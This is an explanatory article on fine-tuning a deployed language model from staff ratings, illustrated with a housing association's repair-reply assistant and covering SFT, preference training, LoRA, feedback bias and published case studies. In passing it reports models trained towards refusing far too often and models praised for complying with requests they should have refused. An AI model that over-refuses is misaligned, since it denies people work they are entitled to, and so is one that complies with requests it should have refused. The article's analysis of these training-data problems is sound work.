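# Tuning a deployed language model on an organisation's good and bad responses, and how much human feedback it takes

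## What does tuning a deployed model on good and bad responses mean?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Organisations use such models to answer customers, draft letters and summarise files, and the model is usually one that another company built for general use. Tuning it on good and bad responses means that staff mark its outputs as good or bad, and the organisation or its supplier trains the model further on those marks. The aim is for the model to produce more of what staff approved and less of what they rejected. Engineers call this further training fine-tuning. It uses a chosen set of examples, smaller than the set used in the original training, and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

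### What the model is before anyone tunes it

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Suppose a draft letter has got as far as "As a gesture of". A typical model will give "goodwill" a probability near 1 and leave almost nothing for the thousands of other tokens. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

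P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Here the prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to write, and the bar means "given". The weights determine every probability on the right-hand side, so the same prompt and weights give the same probabilities. The software may still draw a different token each time, so the same message can get different replies. Modern models have billions to trillions of weights, according to *Lecture 1*, part of a course by Lambert, a researcher who has helped build several open models.

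A model first gets its weights from pretraining. The developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the model and adjusts the weights to make each token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text but rather bad at answering questions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a large pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and then stopped.

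The developer does this further training, its own fine-tuning, before the organisation gets the model, so anything the organisation does comes on top of both pretraining and fine-tuning. The developer's fine-tuning takes little computing power compared with pretraining, about 2% of the total for one well-known early model according to the textbook chapter *Understanding Foundation Models*. But it produces much of the behaviour users notice, such as answering the question, keeping a civil tone and following instructions.

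### Why a capable model misses the house standard

In an invented example, staff at a housing association use an AI assistant, built on a commercial model, to draft replies to tenants who ask for repairs. A member of the repairs team reads each draft and sends it, edits it or throws it away. A tenant writes, "No hot water since this morning and the boiler is showing a fault code. I've got a baby here. When is someone coming?"

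A good draft would read, "I'm sorry you have no hot water, especially with a baby at home. This counts as an urgent repair. Our heating engineer will phone you this afternoon to arrange a visit, and we will have your hot water working within three working days, by the end of Friday."

An example of a bad response is "I'm so sorry to hear this, and I completely understand how stressful it must be with a little one. Please be assured that we are treating it as a priority. As a gesture of goodwill, we will credit £50 to your rent account for the inconvenience."

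The bad draft promises money that the repairs team has no authority to offer. Under the association's policy, only the complaints team can offer money, and only after looking into a complaint. The draft also fails to answer the tenant's one question. Its English is fine and its tone is warm, and someone who knew nothing of the association might well prefer it.

The house standard is the organisation's own set of requirements for content, policy, tone and format. In this case it includes the three-day deadline for hot water, the rule about money, and the rule that every reply names the next step and the date by which the repair will be done. A general model has most likely never been trained on these requirements. It has been trained on a great deal of customer correspondence from other firms, many of which give small credits, so it is quite likely to offer a goodwill payment in an apologetic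 letter. The model's general skill does not prevent this mistake, and if anything its fluency makes the mistake harder for a busy reader to spot.

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, gives a small demonstration of the gap. Its example is a fictional firm that wants energetic, very friendly replies. GPT-4.1 mini first answered 50 test questions after being told only that it was a customer-support assistant, and a second model scored the answers for tone from 0 to 4. The average was about 2.5, between politeness without obvious enthusiasm (2) and visible enthusiasm (3), which would be acceptable at most firms. Yet the same model had written the firm's ideal replies for the training set when instructed to be "outrageously friendly". It could already write such replies, but in the test it hadn't been told that the firm wanted them. This is limited evidence, because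 a friendly tone is much easier to ask for than a repairs policy.

### Imitating good replies, and using bad ones as well

Fine-tuning on staff judgements comes in two main forms, and they differ in what they do with the £50 draft.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses token by token. The association would collect good replies to real messages, and training would adjust the weights to make each token of those replies more probable after the message that prompted it. Training does this by reducing the loss, a number that measures how low a probability the model assigns to the good reply. SFT would not use the £50 draft itself, but staff could rewrite the draft into something they would send, and the model could learn from that correction.

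Preference training uses both good and bad responses, and makes the good ones more likely relative to the bad ones. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model's prediction of the next token, while preference training adjusts the response as a whole and also shows the model which types of response to avoid. BlueDot's introductory explainer, *What is supervised fine-tuning?*, says people can judge responses by choosing between two answers to the same prompt, placing answers on a scale, or labelling them "good" or "bad". A rating is a judgement of one response by itself, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, and a comparison is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

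An organisation can use both forms. OpenAI recommends SFT on some of the preferred responses first, then preference training on pairs of good and bad responses, because a model that already tends to give good responses needs smaller changes in the second stage.

Organisations often use "supervised fine-tuning" (SFT) to mean tuning on both good and bad responses, presumably because staff supervise the process. In machine learning, the term has a narrower meaning, which is training on examples that each include the answer the model should give. Specialists also use terms inconsistently. *Understanding Foundation Models* warns that some people use "instruction finetuning" for SFT alone and others for SFT and preference training together. The difference can matter to an organisation because a supplier who sells SFT in the strict sense will have no use for the thumbs-down ratings that staff have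 collected.

### Changing weights, writing instructions and looking things up

Tuning is one of several ways to bring a model closer to an organisation's standard, and the others leave its weights unchanged. O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. Finetuning* distinguishes prompt-based methods, which give the model instructions, context and tools, from fine-tuning, which adjusts its weights.

The association could write a page of instructions ("Do not offer compensation. Always give the deadline for the repair.") and have its software put it before every tenant's message. The page changes the probabilities of the next tokens because it is part of the prompt, so the old behaviour returns when the page is removed.

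Retrieval works through the prompt too. When the message about the boiler arrives, software searches the association's documents for the passage on hot water and adds it to the prompt, which then includes the three-day deadline. This suits facts that change. If the association moves the deadline to two days, someone edits one document, whereas a model trained on hundreds of examples containing "three working days" would keep writing that until somebody retrained it. OpenAI says SFT is not good for adding entirely new knowledge and points developers to retrieval instead.

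Looking things up has limits, however. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a software company whose in-house system for describing data does not appear in public training text. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests. With agents and tools, which let a model take several steps and run software, the best general models passed around 60%, taking roughly two minutes per response. These are C3 AI's own figures, from a post explaining why it tunes models, and programming against an unfamiliar system is much harder than quoting a deadline to a tenant. They do show that a model can have a document in its prompt and still be unable to work from it.

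Everyday use of the word "training" also blurs this boundary. The case study *South Cambridgeshire*, about an English district council's contact-centre chatbot, describes the council "training the AI model" on its website and policy documents. This may well mean that the chatbot looks up the documents, without any change to the model's weights. The council set its own target of 90% accuracy, which it considered the top of the industry's usual range, and reported reaching 93% after staff testing had found faults to fix.

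Organisations that want to change a model's weights have fewer suppliers to choose from than at the start of 2026. OpenAI has closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers, and according to its *Deprecations* page the remaining customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, noted in May that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were still open to tuning through cloud services. Organisations can also tune open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. When OpenAI retires a base model, every version that customers tuned from it stops working, whereas they can move a page of written instructions to the next model in an afternoon, though it may need some rewriting.

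### A short history of learning from ratings

The idea of improving a deployed system from its users' reactions predates today's assistants. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a small-talk chatbot that gathered its own training examples. It estimated from each human reply whether the person was satisfied. If they seemed to be, their reply became an example to imitate. Otherwise the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said, and the answer became a different kind of example. Retraining on these examples improved the chatbot's conversation. The researchers never trained it to imitate its own replies, because that can reinforce a model's existing faults. The system was modest by present standards, since it chose its replies from about 128,000 ready-made ones and its users were paid crowdworkers.

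A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) turned to comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, partly because imitation alone treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same sort of error. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new responses as the human judges would. They then tuned the summarising model to earn high scores. Judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. The researchers coached the hired judges until they matched the researchers' own view of a good summary, which is similar to what an organisation does with a house standard.

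Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, combined SFT and preference training to make InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Forty contractors wrote model answers for SFT and ranked the model's outputs for preference training. Most of the prompts came from people already using an earlier version. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values at large. That is a limitation for a general assistant, but a housing association wants a model fitted to the preferences of its own repairs team.

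Developers' recipes for tuning models have since grown far more elaborate. Lambert and Timbers (2026) judge in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that these recipes changed more in the past year than in the three before it. But an organisation tuning on staff ratings still works with the older parts: examples to imitate, pairs of responses to compare, and a model to retrain.

### The working cycle

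Tuning a deployed model is a repeated cycle of deploying, rating, training and testing. The association deploys the assistant with its instructions and repairs policy. Staff rate the drafts as they handle them, giving a thumbs up to the reply with the Friday deadline and a thumbs down to the one with the £50. Once there are enough ratings, someone turns them into training examples and produces a tuned version. The old and new versions then answer the same held-out test set, which contains rated examples not used in training, and staff compare the results. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide starts with a round of testing, before any other step, to set a baseline. If the new version does better, it replaces the old one, and staff start rating its drafts, which will also have faults.

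## How does a staff rating become a training example?

Training a model on the £50 draft requires the tenant's message, the draft and some indication of what was wrong. A thumbs-down provides only a vague indication that something was wrong, so someone has to match the rating to a record of the model's prompt and reply, work out what the rater objected to, and often write a better reply. The amount of work depends on what staff record when they rate the draft.

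### What staff can record

| Form of feedback | Cost to the rater | Training it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | One click after reading the draft | SFT on approved drafts; preference training, with methods that accept single responses |
| Score, such as 1 to 5 | One click and a finer judgement | The same, once someone sets a pass mark; training a reward model |
| Comparison | Reading two drafts for one message | Preference training on the pair; training a reward model |
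| Correction | Some minutes of rewriting, which staff may have to do anyway | SFT on the corrected reply; preference training, with the original draft as the bad response |
| Written comment | Typing a sentence or two | Usually none until a person or a model has used the comment to write a better reply |
| Implicit sign, such as sending, editing or discarding a draft | Nothing extra | The same as thumbs, with more misreadings |

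People find scores harder to give than thumbs, although scores look more informative. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, tested feedback forms for eBay's AI features with 13 eBay users. Most preferred thumbs to a five-star scale, which one said had "too many shades of gray". Some thought a thumb rated the text they had just received, however, and others thought it rated the whole feature. Most liked a short list of ready-made reasons, with a box for details. The association could use such a list ("wrong deadline", "unauthorised promise", "question not answered"), because otherwise a thumbs-down on the £50 draft counts equally against the £50 and the apology.

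Corrections carry the most information. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a single edited draft provides a reply to imitate, a pair of better and worse replies, and a measure of how much the user had to change. They tested the first two uses on 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, using a language model to simulate one user who fixed every fault and another who fixed only some.

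For summaries, the untuned model's drafts needed an average of 0.95 edits per word. SFT on the thorough user's corrections cut this to 0.54, but SFT on the partial user's corrections barely helped (0.93). Preference training did better than SFT with the partial corrections (0.83) and worse with the thorough ones (1.08). For emails, it did better than SFT with both sets of corrections. Busy staff will often act like the partial user, deleting the £50, leaving a clumsy sentence alone and pressing send. Their reply is better than the draft it replaced, so the two make a fair preference pair, but the reply isn't necessarily good enough to imitate.

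Written comments contain more information than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but they are messier. On one set of tasks held out of training, *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) reports a score of 21.3 before training, 29.1 after training on numerical ratings alone, and 41.2 with the method's usual feedback, which includes written explanations. But one comment can contain several requests. Suppose a member of staff writes, "Hot water is three days, not 20. Say something about the baby. And can you draft the gutter letter?" Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, would separate this into a fix that every valid reply needs, a preference that suits this case, and an unrelated request. Their system trains one add-on to the model on the fixes and another on the preferences, and does not train on the unrelated requests. This sorting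 matters in practice. When Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model sort complaints from real conversations, it judged that only 47.9% should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

Users give implicit signs of approval or annoyance far more often than they give ratings. *UXBench* (2026) counts 65 dislikes, 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased requests in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google rated 0.6% of the turns in their conversations. A language model found approval or annoyance in the developers' follow-up messages for about 8% of turns, and its labels matched those of human readers on 75% of a checked sample.

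The association is better placed than either, because staff must do something with every draft. But a hurried staff member may send the £50 draft after only half reading it, or discard a good one because the tenant has just phoned.

### From the log to the dataset

The first step is to log everything that went into the draft when the model writes it: the tenant's message, the written instructions, the passages the search returned and the model version. The log also needs the draft, the rating and the reply that staff finally sent. Without the passages, nobody can later work out why a draft gave the wrong deadline.

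The next step is to remove personal data. The boiler message may include a name, an address and a phone number, and staff comments may repeat them. Replacing these with invented details is probably safer than using placeholders, because a model trained on letters that begin "Dear [NAME]" may write that to tenants.

Someone then has to find out which part of the system failed, because a thumbs-down is often misleading about this. Suppose the model drafts a reply to a tenant with no hot water, promising a repair within 20 working days, and a member of staff rightly marks it as bad. The search had returned the passage on routine repairs, which gives 20 working days, and the model copied that figure, so the search needs fixing. Training against this draft would push the model slightly towards disregarding the documents in its prompt, and so would training on a correction to "three working days"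 if the wrong passage stayed in the prompt. The case can still become a training example if someone puts the right passage into the prompt and asks the model for a new draft.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for telling these failures apart. If the retrieved passages lacked the information needed, retrieval is at fault, whatever the model then wrote. If the passages were adequate but the reply departed from them, the model is at fault. If the passages and the reply both seem sound, the supposed right answer or the evaluation may be wrong, and a person should check. The rule identified the right cause for 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers.

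Real systems have more places to fail. The search may find the right passage but the software drop it before it reaches the prompt, a case that *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats separately. Some systems search several times before answering, so an early mistake may show up only at the end. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known steps of such a system. When the fault was in the second or third search, an AI judge and a method that repaired one step at a time each located it in only 25% to 48% of failures.

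Retrieval is also a substantial source of error. In the question-answering system described in *FAIR-RAG* (2025), it caused 32.5% of errors, about as many as writing the answer did (31.0%). The system's other steps caused the rest.

Once staff have corrected the drafts where the model was at fault, someone removes duplicates and then divides the examples into a training set and a held-out test set. Duplicates are removed first because forty tenants may report the same boiler fault in nearly the same words. If copies end up in both sets, the model can score well on the test by reproducing replies it was trained on.

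### NVIDIA's internal assistant

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at NVIDIA in unusual detail. The company's assistant answers employees' questions about topics such as benefits, policies and holidays. More than 30,000 employees have access to it, and about 800 use it in a week, asking some 2,000 distinct questions. A language model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialised components. A later step rephrases the question as search terms, and the system then retrieves documents and writes an answer.

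In three months, employees gave 729 thumbs up and 495 thumbs down. At 2,000 questions a week, they asked about 26,000 questions in that time and rated just under 5% of them. The true share may be lower, because the weekly figure leaves out repeated questions.

Shukla and colleagues traced 26 of the 495 thumbs down (5.25%) to the router. In one case, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays, when the answer was in the company's policies. To build a training set, they had a language model look for misrouted questions. It flagged 140, of which 32 were real errors. They do not explain why this differs from the earlier count of 26. They also say the model detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but by their figures 77% is the share of its flags that were false alarms (108 of 140).

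The 32 corrections were added to 729 original examples, which were apparently the questions with a thumbs up. This gave 761 examples, or 685 after duplicates were removed. A 60/40 split of the 685 gives about 411 examples for training and 274 for testing.

Rephrasing errors took more labour. The team read 250 of the thumbs-down cases and found 10 of these errors. In one, the system had expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team", but RESS stands for Real Estate and Site Services. The paper estimates the error rate at 3.2%, although 10 out of 250 is 4%. The team chose four of the ten as patterns and had Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model, write about 5,000 similar examples from pages on the company's intranet. They used 80% of the examples for training, 10% for checks during development and 10% for the final test.

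The team then tuned smaller models with LoRA. In the table, 70B means 70 billion weights.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Llama 3.1 70B, the original router | 96% | 0.26 |
| Routing | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 14% | 0.08 |
| Routing | Llama 3.1 8B, prompt-tuned only | 86% | 0.08 |
| Routing | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 |
| Routing | Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 94% | not given |
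| Routing | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 94% | not given |
| Rephrasing | Llama 3.1 70B, the original | 73.8% | 1.9 |
| Rephrasing | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 77.5% | 1.1 |

The tuning mainly let a small model match a large one. Small models are cheaper and faster to run, but the router became no more accurate. If the 729 examples were the large model's own routings, counted as correct because employees liked the answers, then its score of about 96% would be almost automatic, because it would be right on those 729 and wrong on the other 32. In that case, the small model would have learned mostly to copy the large one.

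The rephrasing gain of 3.7 percentage points is 18 or 19 answers on a synthetic test set of about 500. Together the two changes save about one second of a typical 12-second response. Shukla and colleagues show two employee questions that the system now answers properly, but they don't report a new thumbs-down rate.

Few ratings became corrections. About 26,000 questions yielded 32 routing corrections and four rephrasing patterns, or roughly one for every 700 questions. The other 453 thumbs down (91.5%) had different or unidentified causes, including problems with retrieval and with writing the answer, and the team did not tune on them. The team found reading complaints by hand unworkable at a larger scale, and company privacy rules restricted the storage of complete questions and answers.

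### Who rates, and what that does to the data

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from a biased sample of users. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) notes that feedback buttons attract satisfied and dissatisfied users more than neutral ones, and that asking people for feedback introduces a different bias. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where only 34% of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of answers were good.

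A moderate difference in people's habits is enough to produce a gap of that size. Suppose the association's model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 830 are good. If staff rate 4% of the good drafts and 38% of the bad ones, they give 33 thumbs up and 65 thumbs down, an approval rate of 34%. At NVIDIA, however, about 60% of the ratings were positive.

One remedy is to work out the approval rate for each topic and weight it by how common the topic is:

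estimated quality = sum over topics of (topic's share of all drafts) × (approval rate among its rated drafts)

This stops a large number of ratings on boilers from dominating the result. But it assumes that staff are equally likely to rate good and bad drafts within a topic, which isn't true in the example above. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add rough prior knowledge of how often users give each kind of rating. In their simulations, the plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their corrected estimate missed it by 22 to 33 points without the prior knowledge and by 4 to 13 with it.

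An employer can more simply assign staff a random sample of drafts to rate, or build rating into the job, as Airbnb does with its support agents. This helps with training as well as measurement. Voluntary ratings will cover many infuriating drafts but few dull, adequate ones, and if two keen staff members supply most of them, the model will learn those two people's preferences.

### How much a model can learn from them

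Researchers disagree about the value of feedback that users give in passing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large public collections of conversations and called this feedback noisy. They trained models towards responses that users had praised and away from those they had criticised. One model's score on a test of short questions stayed close to 6.09 out of 10, but its score on longer, harder questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3 when trained on one collection and to 24.3 when trained on the other. A second model mostly improved. Some users had thanked the model for complying with requests it should have refused, so their praise was a poor guide to quality.

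Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers using the complaints. Training on these rewrites raised scores on the short questions. On the long questions, it did less well than training on answers the stronger model wrote without seeing any complaints.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that user feedback is little use. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to repair them with and without simulated feedback. A small model fixed 43% of the errors without feedback and 78% with an explanation of the fix. In a smaller test, it fixed 49% without feedback, 60% when told only that a problem existed, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% with the full explanation. This suggests that a thumbs-down has some value, though much less than a comment.

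They attribute the earlier result to AI judges. In real conversations where only the answer revised with feedback had resolved the complaint, an AI judge preferred that answer in 34% of cases for a large model and 54% for a small one. The argument is persuasive for the planted errors, where the right answer is known, but weaker for the real conversations, because human checkers agreed only slightly with the automatic verdicts on whether an answer had resolved the complaint. The experiments also tested revision alone, without changing any model's weights.

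*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) changed the models' weights and found that a few bad training examples can ruin a model. Small models practised on a simulated shopping site and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased the user. In one experiment, three of five models collapsed after the first night, having trained on one to three failed attempts for which the simulated user had politely thanked them. Across 97 runs, the larger the share of failures among a model's training examples, the worse it ended up (a rank correlation of −0.81). These models had only 0.6 billion weights, and a larger model, or one trained less often, might well be less affected by bad examples.

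In a further test, the simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had completed their request, and 80% of the examples the models learned from were failures that the customers had thanked them for. The association's staff are in a similar position when they rate a draft on the day it is written. They can see an unauthorised £50, but not whether the heating engineer will phone that afternoon. A thumbs-up for a promised visit therefore needs checking against the repairs record before the draft goes into the training set.

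## How does training on good responses change the model?

Suppose the association has checked its approved and corrected drafts and has 500 replies it would be glad to send. SFT makes these replies more probable by repeating one small calculation for every token in them.

### Measuring the loss

Software first joins the written instructions, the retrieved passages, the tenant's message and the good reply into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens to mark where the reply starts and ends. The model then gives a probability to each token of the reply, based on all the tokens before it. It does not write its own reply at this stage, so even where it would have produced a different token, its next prediction is based on the token in the good reply.

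The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and the loss grows as the probability falls. Engineers call this cross-entropy, and average it over the n tokens of the reply:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln P(token 1) + ln P(token 2) + … + ln P(token n)]

The good reply about the boiler contains the sentence "This counts as an urgent repair." The table shows invented probabilities for the last three words of that sentence, before and after some training. Each word counts as one token.

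| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| urgent | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| repair | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Mean | | 0.84 | | 0.53 |

The probability of the whole phrase rises from 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 to 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.204. Among drafts that reach "This counts as", about one in twelve would continue with this phrase before training, and about one in five afterwards.

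The model is still very unlikely to reproduce a whole reply word for word. At a mean loss of 0.53, a reply of 60 tokens has a probability of about one in 60 trillion. Training noticeably changes how often the model's drafts have the features that many of the good replies share, such as a repair category and a date.

Only the tokens of the reply count towards the loss. If the tenant's message counted too, training would also make the model better at writing tenants' complaints. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a project to make a model's refusals more psychologically informed, followed this practice with 7,019 training examples. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, but replies written by people don't include any, so the association may also need to add it. *PsychoSafe* used a second model to write reasoning that would lead to each human reply, then trained on both together.

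### From the loss to new weights

The model gives every possible token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities so that a higher score gives a higher probability. The gradient measures how the loss would change if each score rose slightly. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives this gradient for SFT as the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct token, and the predicted probability itself for every other token.

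Suppose that after "This counts as an" the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.2 and "emergency" 0.7. The gradient is −0.8 for "urgent" and +0.7 for "emergency". Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so the score for "urgent" goes up and the score for "emergency" goes down. For "repair", which already had a probability of 0.8, the gradient is only −0.2. Training therefore changes the scores most where the model gave the good reply's next word a low probability, and hardly at all where it would have written the same word anyway.

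The software then works backwards through the model to find how much each weight affected these scores, and changes it a little:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient for that weight

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Software normally averages the gradient over a batch of examples before changing the weights, so that one unusual reply has less influence. An epoch is a full pass through the training set. With 500 replies in batches of 10, the software updates the weights 50 times per epoch.

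These settings matter, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They work at Baseten, which tunes models for customers, and did about a thousand training runs on data from four customers' tasks. With a LoRA add-on, one learning rate worked well for every model they tried. At three times that rate, a Llama model with 8 billion weights did no better than its untuned version in 16 runs.

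The loss on examples kept out of training was lowest after about two epochs. By eight epochs it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, a sign that the models were memorising the training replies. Yet an AI judge rated the models' answers as good or better after eight epochs. O'Neill and colleagues still recommend about two, because longer training made the models worse at following other instructions. The loss is useful for comparing runs of the same model with different learning rates, but unreliable for deciding when to stop training.

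### LoRA: training an add-on

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. The weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, and LoRA pairs each original matrix W with two much thinner ones, A and B, which are all it trains:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here r, the rank, is the number of rows in A and columns in B, and α is a scaling number chosen before training. B × A has the same shape as W, so it can change every entry of W, but only through combinations of r patterns. B starts as all zeros, so training starts from the original model.

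A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the whole add-on has about 3 million weights at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines.

LoRA needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, which usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model. LoRA also needs only about two-thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning. For each matrix, full fine-tuning has three steps that take equal amounts of computation: running the input forward, passing the error back to earlier layers, and working out the change to W. LoRA replaces the third step with a much smaller calculation on A and B. One server can also hold many add-ons for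 the same model, so the association could keep one for repairs and another for rent enquiries.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning, and reached the same final result, under two conditions. The first is that the add-on covers all the model's layers, especially the MLP layers, which hold most of the weights. Many earlier users had applied it only to the attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens. An add-on with 250 million weights on the attention layers did worse than one with 240 million on the MLP layers.

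The other condition is that the add-on is large enough for the data. By Thinking Machines' rule of thumb, a dataset contains at most about one bit of information per token. The association's 500 replies, at 60 tokens each, would contain at most about 30,000 bits. Even a rank-1 add-on to an 8-billion-weight model has a hundred times that many weights.

In 72 matched comparisons, O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA never reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning, though it typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. When they judged the models' answers instead of the loss, LoRA did as well or better. Ranks below 64 did slightly worse and ranks above 64 gained almost nothing, although the researchers did not adjust the learning rate for each rank.

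Poorly chosen learning rates may explain some of the gaps in earlier comparisons. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained two small models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than LoRA. When they searched for the best rate for each method on one of the models, the two methods were equivalent. Thinking Machines puts the best rate for LoRA at 10 times that for full fine-tuning, while O'Neill and colleagues put it at about 33 times. By either estimate, a rate copied from a guide to full fine-tuning is far too low for LoRA.

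LoRA has many modified versions, but an organisation probably doesn't need to compare them. The methods tested in *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) never differed by more than 1.67% on mathematics or 2.15% on programming.

Large datasets are harder for LoRA. Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, used about 100,000 prompt-response pairs on programming and mathematics. LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning at ranks 16 and 64, and caught up at rank 256. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) showed in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures even when they score equally. For a few hundred or a few thousand letters, though, the evidence favours LoRA, because it saves a lot with little difference in quality.

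### Approved drafts and corrected drafts

Some of the 500 good replies are drafts that staff approved unchanged, and the others are drafts that staff corrected. The training calculation is the same for both kinds, but the model learns different things from each.

Training only on approved responses is filtered fine-tuning, which researchers usually call rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) treats it as ordinary supervised fine-tuning in which each response has a weight of 1 if it passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The £50 draft gets a 0, so it has no effect on the model's weights. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), ignoring bad responses keeps training stable, because training that lowers their probability can keep lowering it without limit and wreck the model.

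The drawback is that the model learns from responses it could already write. Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *Is it RL or Data?* with counting problems that a program could mark exactly. A small untuned model made 192 attempts at each of 100 problems, and Chaudhry trained it on the correct attempts. When the model always chose its most probable token, it solved 67.3% of new problems before training and between 65.9% and 69.6% afterwards, depending on which problems it was trained on.

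The training raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54% when software drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, as it does in most assistants. The model was also more likely to finish within the length limit and to state its answer clearly. But rewarding the model just for stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised this accuracy to 60.3%, so the gain may have come entirely from better formatting.

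A method that also learned from the failed attempts solved 8 to 11 percentage points more problems than filtered fine-tuning. Part of that advantage came from making new attempts as the model improved. When Chaudhry repeated the filtering three times with new attempts, filtered fine-tuning closed 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap.

This was one artificial task and one small model, and a housing association has different aims. A model that writes a good reply half the time would be much more useful if it did so nine times in ten, and filtered fine-tuning suits that kind of improvement. The method can't help where the model never produces a good reply. In a set of 100 problems, five had no correct answer in 192 attempts, and the association's model normally makes one attempt per tenant.

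Corrections can fill that gap. When a member of staff deletes the £50 and adds "within three working days, by the end of Friday", most of the letter is still the model's own wording, to which it already gives a high probability. The new words have low probabilities, so they produce most of the gradient, and training concentrates on what the staff member changed.

SFT on a corrected letter also reinforces any fault the staff member left in, because every token of the letter is a target. That is why SFT on partial corrections did so little in the experiments by Misra and colleagues. They had the best results when they trained several versions of the model, each using the edits differently, and then gave more of the work to the versions whose drafts needed the least editing.

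For the Baseten data, a model drafted each training response, an evaluator graded it and explained any failure, and the model revised it until it passed. Tuning on these corrected responses raised scores, such as the share of answers that pass, by 0.32 to 0.66 on three of the four tasks. On the fourth task, about leasing, the models already scored well before tuning and gained little. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the test used the same criteria that had shaped the training data.

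### Balance, format and masked turns

SFT teaches a model how often to give each kind of response, as well as how to word it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* gives the example of a training set in which 60% of the responses say "I cannot answer this", when only 5% should in actual use. A model tuned on that set will probably refuse far too often.

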